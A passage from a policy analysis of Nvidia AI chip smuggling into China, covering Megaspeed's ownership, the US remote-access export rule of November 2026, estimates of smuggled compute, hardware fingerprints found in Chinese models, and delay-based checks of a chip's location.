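For most of these sales, the buyer's ownership matters more legally than the chips' location. If Megaspeed's ultimate parent is in China, every sale to it since November 2023 needed a licence, even if the chips never left Malaysia. If its owners are really Singaporean, it could lawfully buy the chips and rent them to Chinese companies.

On paper, a Singapore company called Swiftdata owns all of Megaspeed. AsiaOne found that Swiftdata was formed only in October 2023 and that the same two Singapore citizens are the only listed officers of both companies. Megaspeed was called 7Road International until March 2023. 7Road is also the name of a games company in Shenzhen.

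C4ADS found that Megaspeed has a network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China. Ganguly (2026), in *The ‘Red Flags’ Behind Nvidia Customer Megaspeed*, uses corporate records to connect the company to past Chinese state investment. Neither finding settles the legal issue, because an investor that has sold its stake is not a parent company and C4ADS reports only possible ties. Nvidia has said that Megaspeed is wholly owned by a company outside China and has no Chinese shareholders, while former US officials argued that its links to China should have ruled out the sales.

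The role of Alice Huang, also known as Huang Le, is unclear as well. Press reports say she founded Megaspeed in its present form, and she was its managing director for eight months in 2023. But Tom's Hardware reports that she did not leave until July 2025, when she departed quietly. Nvidia's general counsel told a White House official that she was "not as important" in the company as she claimed.

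Jensen Huang, who is not related to her, has acknowledged an affair with her. According to The New York Times, US intelligence agencies believed she was passing information to Beijing. China's embassy calls the allegations groundless, and Singapore's home affairs ministry says it did not investigate such links. The relationship is a reason to ask how carefully Nvidia vetted this customer, but it is not evidence that chips went to China.

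### The data centre in Shanghai

Better evidence of smuggling comes from a site in China itself. *Bloomberg details web of Chinese AI companies with smuggled NVIDIA chips* (Moon, 2026) summarises a mid-November 2026 Bloomberg report on a group of Chinese companies linked to Alice Huang and smuggled Nvidia chips. Two weeks later Bloomberg found Blackwell hardware at a Shanghai data centre called the Yangtze River Delta Project. The Business Times also reported this in *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026).

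The reporters found the hardware in loan documents. *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026) reports that a company called Shanghai Shuoyao had pledged a GB300 rack with 72 chips as security for a 96 million yuan loan (about $14 million). The filing included the rack's serial number, and a public warranty database showed that Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, had built the rack. Gigabyte said it complies with the law and declined to name its first customer.

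Another company, Shanghai Kezhan, listed a GB200 server and 32 servers with H200 chips when it borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025 from a leasing firm owned by a Shanghai government agency. Chinese law doesn't forbid owning such equipment, so borrowers don't need to hide serial numbers from a Chinese regulator. American investigators can read the same filings.

At the average price in the Malaysian import records, 72 GB300 chips cost about $3.2 million. In China, where a server with eight B300s sold for $2.8 million in early November, the same number of chips might sell for $25 million. If the rack was the main security for Shuoyao's loan, the bank must have valued it closer to the Chinese price.

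Nobody has shown that this hardware came from Megaspeed. Shuoyao describes its ties to the company as "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation", and Stan notes that the rack's route to Shanghai is unclear. The equipment in the two filings contains only a few hundred chips, less than 1% of the missing 50,000. Gigabyte's sales records should contain the rack's serial number, so they could show whether it passed through Malaysia.

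### The remote access rule

On 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) largely ended the difference between its controls on renting advanced chips and its controls on buying them. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) calls the change "a logical extension of existing controls". The rule uses the administration's official term for AI, "super intelligence", but the controls cover the same chips as before.

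The rule requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if the company doing so has "knowledge" that the chips will go into a data centre that gives Chinese companies access to a significant volume of computing power. It does not regulate the rental contract directly. A company counts as Chinese if its headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, including Hong Kong, or in Macau. The rule applies in the same way to companies from other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS judges applications case by case.

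Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as an aggregate total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million. A B200 does about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Multiplying 2,250 by 16 gives a TPP of 36,000, so it takes about 333 B200s to reach the threshold.

| Chip | Approximate TPP | Chips for 12 million TPP | Eight-chip servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,800 | 760 | 95 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 333 | 42 |
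| B300 | 56,000 | 214 | 27 |

Reaching the limit costs about $27 million with H100 servers at $280,000 each, or about $15 million with B300 servers at $550,000 each. More small operators will cross it as chips improve.

A Chinese company that stays below the limit can still do research, fine-tune models and train models a couple of years behind the best. At 40% utilisation, 760 H100s running for a year do nearly 10²⁵ operations, about three times what DeepSeek-V3 needed. They would take about three centuries to match a possible leading training run of late 2026. INF Tech's 2,300 chips exceed the limit about sevenfold.

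The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. US regulations define a transfer within a foreign country as a change in an item's end use or end user, so a data centre can transfer chips without moving any servers. If a Malaysian operator bought chips for a local bank and later rents them to a company in Shenzhen, it needs a licence once the total passes 12 million TPP. The rule also applies to operators that had no part in the original sale.

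Operators that already served such customers have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". Because applying by then is not enough, a slow decision by BIS could force an operator to choose between cutting off a customer and risking its future supply of chips.

Commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, do not need a licence. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. This exception could be hard to police because the chips that rank videos can also train language models. That change of use would require a licence, but the customer controls the software and the operator may see only that the machines are busy. An operator could ask for a description of the work and check it against power use and network traffic, but could not be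 certain from either what a chip is computing.

### Adding up linked sites

Operators could avoid a limit on each building by splitting a cluster across several smaller sites. BIS therefore adds up the computing power in "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

Suppose the trader with 16,000 H100s leaves them in 50 Malaysian data centres, 320 in each, and rents them to a company in Shenzhen. Each site provides 5.1 million TPP, less than half the limit. If one operator runs all 50 as a single cloud service, splitting the servers between buildings doesn't avoid the limit, because the sites count together as 253 million TPP, 21 times the amount allowed.

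The outcome is less certain if 50 independent operators each rent out 320 chips and none has linked its site to the others. The customer could link the sites with its own software, using training methods that need little communication between them, and the operators might not know. BIS could argue that the sites work as a unified whole, but it would have to prove that somebody knew this when supplying the chips.

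A customer that only wants to run finished models doesn't need to link the sites. For that purpose, fifty unconnected sites provide almost as much useful capacity as one large cluster, and they have no network that would cause them to be counted together.

The Diffusion Rule's exemption for small orders had a similar weakness. To catch a customer that spreads its rentals among unrelated operators, BIS would need reports of who rents what and would have to add up the rentals by ultimate parent company.

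Hidden ownership would also defeat that kind of total, because a Shenzhen company can rent through a new Singapore company with a local director. The rule requires data centres to look into direct and indirect ownership or control by Chinese parties, but they face the same difficulties as sellers dealing with front companies.

An operator can learn more about its customers than a hardware seller can. A seller meets a customer once or twice, while an operator deals with a tenant for months and can see who pays, who asks for technical help and where the connections come from. A tenant can disguise its location with a private network, but keeping up a false identity through a year of support calls is harder than signing one false certificate. The operator must still want to know who the tenant is, and it may have little reason to ask if the tenant is its largest source of income.

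### Licences for five countries

The second part of the rule is the licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers to have a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. The requirement also covers transfers within these countries. The commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

The exclusion for American-headquartered companies lets large American cloud companies keep building in the region. It depends on reports from the exporter and on the assumption that an American address is a sign of a trustworthy buyer.

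CBS News identified two Chinese-owned Nvidia customers in California, RiCloud AI and Aivres. C4ADS did the analysis at CBS's request, according to *Report sheds light on China ties of some US-based Nvidia partners* (Deutscher, 2026). RiCloud AI, a data centre company in San Jose, belongs to Yuxing InfoTech, an investment company based in Shenzhen. Aivres, the server maker in the INF Tech case, is a subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese technology company on the Entity List.

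Aivres dropped the Inspur name after the US listed Chinese companies in the Inspur group in March 2023, according to Kommersant's *CBS* (2026). Aivres itself is not listed and holds Nvidia's highest partner status. Between April 2024 and February 2026, it exported about $3 billion worth of computers with Blackwell chips to Southeast Asia. The buyers, Megaspeed and the Malaysian cloud company Aolani, serve Chinese customers including Alibaba.

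How the new rule treats such companies depends on whether they sell the chips, use them abroad or keep them in the United States.

| Transaction | Does the American exclusion apply? | Licence now needed |
|---|---|---|
| Aivres sells servers to a Singaporean-owned company in Malaysia | No, because the buyer is not American | Yes, for Malaysia |
| A California company with a Chinese parent sends chips to its own site in Malaysia | Apparently, if read alone | Yes, under the older headquarters rule |
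| The same company rents out chips in California to customers in China | Not relevant, because no chip is exported | Apparently not |
| A company with an American parent rents out servers in Malaysia to customers in China | Yes | Only above 12 million TPP |

The Aivres exports are the easiest case. The rule depends on who receives the chips, so having an American address no longer helps the seller. If the rule had applied in 2024, officials could have examined the $3 billion in sales before the servers left.

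A Chinese-owned company in California that ships chips to its own data centre in Malaysia seems to fit the wording of the exclusion, because its headquarters are in the United States. The older headquarters rule still requires a licence, because the company's ultimate parent is in China. But an exporter might see the California address and apply the exclusion without checking who owns the company.

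The new rule does not cover domestic sales, so a Chinese-owned company could apparently buy any number of B300s in San Jose and rent them to its parent in Shenzhen. *CBS Investigation* (Faisal, 2026) says that Nvidia records its sales to RiCloud AI as domestic. American investigators can at least visit a building in the United States and demand its records, which they can't easily do in Malaysia.

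No US authority has accused RiCloud AI or Yuxing of breaking the law. But RiCloud signed an odd contract to lease servers for $120 million to a Taiwanese whisky company, almost 200 times the $609,000 profit that company made last year. The whisky company may have outside finance or plan to rent the capacity to others, and a careful supplier would ask which.

Genuine American ownership doesn't prove that a company is honest either. Hao Global was based in Houston and Janford Realtor in Tampa. A company like either of them could name itself as the end user of servers in Johor, Malaysia, and claim the exclusion. Its name would then appear in the reports to BIS, but that would help only if someone questioned why, for example, a real estate company needed a data centre there.

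On 4 December, CBS News' *Nvidia "core" partner is part-owned by China, has links to its military* (2026) reported that the Chinese government owns part of one of Nvidia's "core strategic partners" in Southeast Asia, and that the company also works with four blacklisted Chinese entities. The headquarters rule depends on a company's ultimate parent, and a shareholder with a small stake is not normally a parent. A partly Chinese-owned company in one of the five countries now needs a licence to receive chips whatever the size of the stake, but one based elsewhere may not.

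### How governments, lawyers and supporters responded

Host governments have mostly defended their own jurisdiction. Singapore's policy is still to enforce only its own laws, including those against fraud, and its police have been investigating Megaspeed on that basis since October 2025.

The new rule could make Singapore's approach more effective. Before November, a cloud company had little reason to lie to its supplier about renting chips to Chinese customers, because renting to them was allowed. Suppliers now have to ask about it, and a false answer could be fraud under Singapore's own law.

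Malaysia has done more to control the chips themselves. In July 2025 its trade ministry began requiring anyone who exports American AI chips from the country, or ships them through it, to get a permit and give 30 days' notice. The ministry also took part in the Megaspeed inspections. The permit rule does not stop Chinese companies from using the chips inside Malaysia, and that use brings the country investment and rent.

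Washington is also pressuring host governments. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, tighter licensing or a lower status in the export control system. That gives host governments a reason to cooperate, but a government that loses its supply of American chips anyway risks less by turning to Chinese ones.

Lawyers for the industry object mainly to how BIS treats existing services. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about earlier deployments "significant but contestable". Operators that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions invested large sums in a business BIS had said it did not regulate, so they have some reason to feel misled. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, only 29 days before existing services need licences.

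Morrison Foerster also advises companies with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. This is sensible compliance for an honest operator, but it also shows that the definition of linked sites will influence how companies build their networks. Some will probably design them to stay just below the limit.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the main argument in favour, that protections for remote use should match those for physical shipments. It also says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which is unusual for a BIS rule. The House of Representatives had shown support for the idea in January 2026, when it passed a bill on remote access by a large majority.

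In PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia*, a former Commerce official says the Diffusion Rule would have given Washington a chance to scrutinise chip buyers as well as exporters. She says the administration did not enforce the rule, which left companies to do their own due diligence.

Within days of the rule, companies had put an "unusually high" number of Nvidia chips up for sale, including thousands of B300s, according to a CNBC report that Deutscher cites. This was probably because operators had bought the chips to serve Chinese customers. Some of those customers may now turn to smugglers, who could get chips from the surplus in Southeast Asia.

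## How much computing power has been smuggled, and what difference it makes

If smugglers buy part of that surplus, they will add to a trade that nobody has measured directly. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, but the true total could be less than half that or more than twice as much. Epoch AI compares chips by their speed with 8-bit numbers, so it counts a B200 as about 2.5 H100s.

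### Two places to count

Researchers can estimate how many chips have been smuggled into China from evidence at either of two stages. Prosecutors or auditors may notice when chips leave lawful channels outside China, and someone usually sells the chips inside China, often openly. The two estimates should roughly agree because nearly every smuggled chip passes through both stages.

Neither count is complete. Grunewald and Fist compare counting smuggled chips with tracing American technology in Russian weapons. Researchers could trace that technology because Ukrainian soldiers collected the hardware, but nobody in China has a similar reason to look for smuggled chips.

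### From alleged cases to a total

Epoch AI's count outside China covers the diversion alleged in indictments and press investigations in 2024 and 2025, except for attempts that had clearly failed. The cases total about 282,000 H100-equivalents, most of them from the Super Micro and Megaspeed allegations. Dividing that figure by the detection rate, the share of smuggling that has come to light, gives a rough total.

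Epoch AI's median estimate of the detection rate is about 25%. The main text gives a range of 10 to 80%, but a note gives 10 to 60%. No data exist on detection rates for chips, so Epoch AI used figures for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%), which it thinks are closer comparisons than drug smuggling.

Dividing 282,000 H100-equivalents by 25% gives 1.1 million, about twice Epoch AI's estimate from the same cases. Epoch AI gets a lower figure because it allows for doubts about the cases. It assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion in Super Micro servers went on to China, as did anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips. It also subtracts about a fifth for inaccurate reporting. Using the middle of both ranges and then subtracting a fifth leaves about 150,000 H100-equivalents to divide by 25%.

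| Assumed detection rate | Total if every alleged chip reached China | Total after the discounts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 million | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 1.1 million | 610,000 |
| 80% | 350,000 | 190,000 |

The full model varies all of these values in a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the total and repeats this many times to see how the results spread. The median from this side is about 530,000, and 90% of the results fall between 180,000 and 1.6 million. That is close to the range in the right-hand column, so uncertainty about the detection rate alone could produce almost the whole spread.

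A single disputed case can also change the total considerably. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, reports that Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of Megaspeed's chips. If Nvidia is right, the 610,000 in the table falls to about 430,000. For Super Micro, the evidence suggests a figure towards the upper end of Epoch AI's range. Grunewald notes that the servers reportedly sent to a firm in Bangkok would have needed over 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, while all of Thailand has only a few hundred.

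### Counting the sellers

For the count inside China, Epoch AI follows a method that Grunewald and Fist developed, which multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells in a year. For 2024 it assumes between 38 and 150 sellers. This is roughly half to twice the 70 or so that The Wall Street Journal found advertising restricted chips. Sales range from 17 chips a month for each seller, the bottom end of press reports, to 1,000. The middle of each range gives:

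75 sellers × 1,600 chips a year = 120,000 chips

Some companies arrange their own imports without a trader. Epoch AI's median assumption is that 82% of smuggled chips pass through sellers that reporters can find, which raises the estimate to about 146,000.

The ranges are so wide that the middle value means little on its own. The yearly total runs from under 8,000 chips, if 38 sellers each sell 17 a month, to 1.8 million, if 150 sellers each sell 1,000 a month. Epoch AI's simulation narrows this range somewhat by letting sales differ between sellers, so that one trader's poor year can offset another's good one.

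The evidence for 2025 is thinner because fewer reporters counted sellers, so Epoch AI widened its range for the number of sellers to 20 to 200. It also allowed for much larger sellers while the H20 was banned, since the Financial Times had reported that a trader called Gate of the Era sold almost $400 million of chips in that period. For 2024 and 2025 together, this side of the model gives about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

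### Blending the two counts

Epoch AI then repeatedly draws a random result from each side and takes a weighted average of the pair. The alleged cases get more weight because indictments contain specific quantities. A very high result from one side is usually paired with an ordinary one from the other, so the averages vary less than the results from either side. This produces the estimate of 660,000, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

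The narrower interval is justified only if the two sides make largely unrelated errors, but they share some evidence. Five cases appear in both Epoch AI's list of diverted chips and its list of resales. Nobody knows how many of the chips on sale in mid-2025 came from the alleged Super Micro scheme. If Epoch AI had picked one side at random in each round instead of averaging the two, the interval would have been roughly 200,000 to 2 million.

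### How the estimates compare

Grunewald and Fist's median estimate for 2024 alone is 140,000 smuggled chips, with a 90% interval of about 20,000 to 800,000. In October 2023, their median for that year was 12,500. Press reports in the meantime led them to raise their estimate about elevenfold. They say they focused on how large-scale smuggling could succeed and probably underestimated its difficulties.

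In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, the analyst Aqib Zakaria estimates that 452,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. For 2024, Zakaria uses Grunewald and Fist's figure of 140,000 chips and counts each as a full H100. Their figure includes weaker A100s, so Epoch AI converts it to 103,000 H100-equivalents.

| Estimate | Year | Chips | H100-equivalents (90% interval) |
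|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |

The estimates are fairly close in the number of chips but differ more in computing power, mainly because Epoch AI thinks about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells.

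The three estimates share sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent studies would be. Epoch AI took its seller counts and sales volumes for 2024 from Grunewald and Fist, and ChinaTalk built on their total. All three depend on a handful of press investigations. The policy analyst Gregory Allen's *Written Testimony* to a House committee describes eight H100 smuggling networks that each completed deals worth more than $100 million, but his account also comes from The Information's interviews with smugglers. If those smugglers exaggerated, every estimate is probably too high.

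The estimates also change together when new cases emerge. The Super Micro charges raised ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000, and that case accounts for half of the computing power in Epoch AI's list.

The Financial Times figure involves less guesswork because it relies on sales contracts and people who knew about the deals. In July 2025, the newspaper's article *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* reported that distributors in three Chinese provinces had sold more than $1 billion worth of restricted chips in three months. Nvidia replied that building data centres from smuggled products was "a losing proposition".

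Epoch AI converts the $1 billion into about 44,000 H100-equivalents. A year of smuggling at that rate would total 176,000, just over a third of Epoch AI's estimate for 2025. The two figures are compatible because reporters can't have seen every contract, but most of Epoch AI's total is still inferred.

### Newer evidence

Customs statistics provide a check independent of smugglers' accounts and court cases. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, an Epoch AI analysis by Juniewicz, compares the two countries' records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. A gap like this would appear if smugglers hid the destination from Malaysian customs but declared the servers truthfully in China.

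At $280,000 to $550,000 per server, the missing $3.2 billion would buy between 46,000 and 91,000 chips. But two countries' trade records often differ for reasons other than smuggling. China generally records where imports were made, so a server built in Malaysia and sold through Hong Kong can appear in China's figures for imports from Malaysia but not in Malaysia's figures for exports to China. Some of the servers may also have held no restricted chips.

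A much larger claim appeared in autumn 2026. According to Grunewald, two people who know Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive, told The Information that she had helped arrange shipments worth at least $7.5 billion, which moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. That is about half of Epoch AI's figure for all chip smuggling through 2025. No court has tested the claim, and it may overlap with the Megaspeed allegations. Even if it is true, the estimated total may not need to rise much, because investigators may just have found a larger share of the trade.

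None of the modelled totals covers 2026, and extrapolating the 2025 trend would be risky. Grunewald and Fist found that in 2024 smuggled chips cost little more than legal ones and arrived within weeks. By November 2026, a B300 server cost about five times as much in China as in the United States. Epoch AI suggests that the recent disruption of several large smuggling operations may have reduced the flow.

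### A third of China's computing power, 3% of the world's

Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents amounts to about a third of China's computing power and 3% of the world's. The American company xAI had roughly the same amount at the end of 2025. Smuggled chips would make up about a fifth of China's total at the low end of the estimate's 90% interval and more than half at the high end.

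The controls aim to limit what China has, so China's total is a more relevant comparison for smuggled chips than the worldwide total, which Nvidia prefers. In October 2026 an Israeli security firm, Lava, found 32 B300 chips in the network of the state-owned company China Telecom, though it couldn't tell where they were located. Nvidia called smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. That is fair when smuggling is compared with Nvidia's worldwide sales.

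The one-third share excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's total of 2.8 million H100-equivalents includes about 1 million from rented chips, and smuggled chips make up only 16% of the total. Grunewald wrote in November 2026 that smuggled and remotely used chips together probably provided almost half of China's AI computing power, compared with 52% in ChinaTalk's estimate.

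A second ChinaTalk analyst estimated the total from the computing power that Chinese models need and also got about 2.8 million. This supports the total but is weak evidence for ChinaTalk's smuggling estimate, because halving that estimate would lower the total by only 8%.

Licensed sales have hardly replaced the illegal trade. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 H200s entered mainland China in the 11 months after Trump allowed their sale, a twelfth of what Epoch AI thinks smugglers brought in during 2025.

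### DeepSeek's Blackwell chips

The most detailed public evidence about how a Chinese developer used restricted chips concerns DeepSeek. In December 2025, The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* cited six people and reported that servers containing Blackwell chips had been dismantled abroad. According to The Decoder, the smugglers favoured eight-chip servers because they are easier to transport and maintain.

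DeepSeek did not comment, Gizmodo reported. Nvidia discussed "phantom data centers" built to deceive it and then taken apart, but did not say whether DeepSeek had any Blackwell chips.

In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwells, which were probably in its data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek got the chips. Nvidia declined to comment and DeepSeek did not respond, according to Arab News. The official also expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs that it had used American chips and to claim that it had used Huawei's, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek withholds latest AI model from US chipmakers including Nvidia sources say*.

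Technical evidence followed in November, when Unemployment Labs published *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. Before training, software fills a model with random-looking numbers. These depend on a starting value, called a seed, and on how the chip divides the work among its processor cores. Traces of the numbers survive training. Unemployment Labs searched about 6 trillion combinations of seeds and ways of dividing the work for ones that would reproduce the traces in published models.

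DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched a B200 or B300, which have 148 cores, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched a GB200 or GB300, which have 152. Four models from Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group also matched Blackwell chips. The best evidence for each of the six models was at least 49 sigma, a measure of distance from ordinary random variation, while chance could be expected to produce at most about 8 sigma. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

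This is strong evidence that DeepSeek created both models on Blackwells, and it probably trained them on the same chips. But this evidence does not show where the chips were, and until November 2026 DeepSeek could generally have rented Blackwells in a country like Malaysia without breaking US rules. Nvidia sells the GB200 and GB300 mainly in large racks, so the V4-Pro result fits poorly with the account of dismantled eight-chip servers, although at least one such rack did reach Shanghai. The smuggling allegation still depends on The Information's sources and an unnamed official.

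Unemployment Labs estimates that training V4-Pro took 2,000 to 2,500 chips for two to three months. Its best estimates for five of the Blackwell models total 6,600 to 9,250 chips, or at most about 23,000 H100-equivalents, which is less than 4% of Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000. Even an amount near the bottom of Epoch AI's interval would have been more than enough for all five final training runs. Most of the smuggled chips are presumably used for other work, such as experiments and running finished models.

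### How far behind Chinese models are

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is the leading open-weight model, meaning one whose developer publishes its parameters. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that it was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December. In October, Epoch AI put the gap between open and closed models in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Both measures leave out models that American companies have built but not released.

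K3.1 Pro is one of the six models with a Blackwell match. According to Grunewald, Chinese financing documents indicate that Moonshot rents banned Nvidia servers inside China, but Moonshot disputes the documents.

It is hard to say how much smuggled chips helped keep the gap small. A training run on 2,500 Blackwell chips for 75 days, at 35% utilisation, would perform between 1 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁵ operations. A leading American run in late 2026 might perform about 3 × 10²⁷, at least 100 times as many. If these estimates are even roughly right, Chinese developers are making up for a large shortage of computing power in some other way.

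Better methods are one explanation. Another is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The official who described DeepSeek's Blackwells said its model probably relied on distilling leading models, according to Deccan Herald. If so, some of the model's ability came indirectly from other companies' computing power.

### Whether the leaks defeat the controls

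Supporters of the controls can argue that they still keep most chips out of China despite smuggling. By ChinaTalk's count, China can use about an eighth of the world's AI computing power, including what it rents. Before the controls, China accounted for about 22% of Nvidia's revenue. If Chinese companies had obtained that share of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents, they would now have 4.4 million. With the controls and no smuggling, they would have about 2.35 million. On this crude comparison, smuggling has undone between a fifth and a third of the reduction caused by the controls.

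Chinese developers' complaints support this view. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Buyers also wouldn't pay five times the American price for a server they could easily do without. But reducing the number of chips is not the final goal, and a three-month gap between released models is a small effect after four years of controls.

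Sceptics think the controls are futile. Quartz wrote in 2025 that the black market had made the debate in Washington "largely academic", citing Chinese companies' plans to install more than 115,000 restricted chips in western China. Quartz did not report that the companies had the chips.

Critics of the export controls can also point to DeepSeek's R1 model, which performed very well on H800s. Nvidia credited "an optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks and hardware", according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026). Grunewald and Fist reject R1 as evidence that the controls failed. DeepSeek bought its H800s before October 2023, when they were still legal, and the chips were only 10 to 30% less capable than those available elsewhere.

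The two arguments for futility also conflict. If smuggled chips keep Chinese companies competitive, stopping the smuggling would set those companies back, but if efficient methods make the chips unimportant, smuggling does little harm. A more convincing version combines the two by arguing that efficient methods reduce what a company needs to a few thousand chips, too few for any border control to stop reliably. The estimates for the Blackwell models fit this version well. It applies less to companies that want to serve hundreds of millions of users, because they need far more chips however efficient their methods are.

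Grunewald and Fist think the controls still constrain China significantly, but that smuggling is serious enough to be a priority. They point out that BIS had about $55 million for export enforcement in 2024, while smugglers made an estimated $140 million in profit from three reported cases. They calculate that civil penalties on 2,100 smuggled H100s a year, less than 2% of their smuggling estimate for 2024, would pay for the budget increase they recommend. They also want the government to put more effort into finding out how large the trade is.

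The main objection to making smuggling an enforcement priority is that buyers who lose their smugglers may find another source. Until recently they could rent the same chips abroad, which would have cancelled much of the benefit. The November 2026 rule on remote access makes renting harder, so stopping a smuggled server now probably reduces China's computing power more than it would have a year earlier. The case for enforcement is therefore stronger than when Grunewald and Fist wrote in 2025, and it doesn't depend on their estimate being exact. Even at the low end of Epoch AI's interval, smugglers brought in several times as much computing power as the licensed H200s that Grunewald counts.

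### What evidence could settle the argument

A random audit would be the best way to improve the estimates, because it would measure the share of chips that are missing without relying on a guess about how much smuggling is detected. BIS could draw 1,000 serial numbers at random from all the AI chips sold to Southeast Asia and require the owners to account for each one. If 100 were missing, the true share missing would be about 10%, give or take two percentage points. The margin would be wider in practice because smugglers take chips in batches. An audit could also find losses that no journalist or prosecutor had suspected.

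Comparing Chinese companies with each other could show how much the chips matter, which a better estimate of the smuggled computing power would not. Unemployment Labs found that the newest models it could examine from Alibaba, Zhipu and Tencent still matched the older Hopper chips. If companies with Blackwells pull ahead of these three over the next year, better chips are probably part of the reason, though the companies also differ in talent and money.

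The shortage in China will also test whether chips are the main constraint on Chinese developers. Servers have become much more expensive, and existing rental services for Chinese customers need licences by 17 February 2027. If chips are the main constraint, developers should start to delay models, limit their services or fall further behind during 2027. If they stay about three months behind while the supply of servers and rented computing power shrinks, the sceptics will have a much better case. Researchers would have to allow for Huawei's output, which could rise, and for distillation, which could keep Chinese models close even if their developers were very short of chips.

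## Checking a chip's location without a visit

An audit of 1,000 randomly chosen serial numbers would be much quicker if officials could verify each chip's rough location over the internet instead of visiting every owner. Nvidia's recent chips already contain the secret keys needed for such checks, and by early December 2026 Congress was close to passing a law on them.

### Timing a signed reply

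The leading method, delay-based location verification, times the same kind of signed reply that inspectors could use to identify a chip:

1. The owner registers the site where the chip will run.
2. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key to prove its identity, and sends it back.
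4. The landmark server stops the clock and checks the signature.
5. It calculates how far away the chip could be, given that time, and compares the result with the registered site.

The number is different every time, so nobody can record an old reply and play it back. Because the message has to travel out and back, the limit is:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a reply that takes 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 kilometres of the landmark server. The chip is usually much closer, since cables rarely run straight and network equipment and signing add delay. Radio links and lasers between satellites carry signals at nearly 300 kilometres per millisecond. A cautious checker would use that speed, which widens the limit to 1,500 kilometres.

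GPS is far more precise than the delay method, but someone nearby can imitate its radio signals. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which set out the delay method in detail, concludes that the method would be harder to fake and still precise enough for export controls. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University puts the delay method's accuracy at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

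### An easy case and a hard one

Suppose an owner registers a chip in Johor, Malaysia, and then moves it to Shenzhen, China, about 2,600 kilometres away. A landmark server in Johor should receive a reply from a local chip within a few milliseconds. The round trip to Shenzhen takes at least 26 milliseconds in fibre, and would take 17 even at the speed of light in a vacuum. If the limit is 10 milliseconds, the chip will fail the check every time.

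A chip that is where its owner says it is may occasionally fail the check because of network congestion, but the checker can try again. Only the fastest reply counts, and a reply from Shenzhen will take at least 17 milliseconds however many times the checker tries.

The method is better at showing that a chip is not where it should be than at finding it, because a failed check does not reveal where the chip has gone. A quick reply to a landmark server in Hong Kong would place the chip near Shenzhen, but the owner can delay or block that reply.

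A chip registered in Lang Son, in northern Vietnam, is much harder to check. The city is about 15 kilometres from the Chinese border and about 190 from Nanning, a large Chinese city. A landmark server in Hanoi could receive a reply from Lang Son in 1.3 milliseconds at the fastest, and from Nanning in 3.2. If the local network is slow enough that chips that really are in Lang Son take up to 4 milliseconds to reply, the limit has to be at least 4 milliseconds, and a chip in Nanning with a good private line could pass too.

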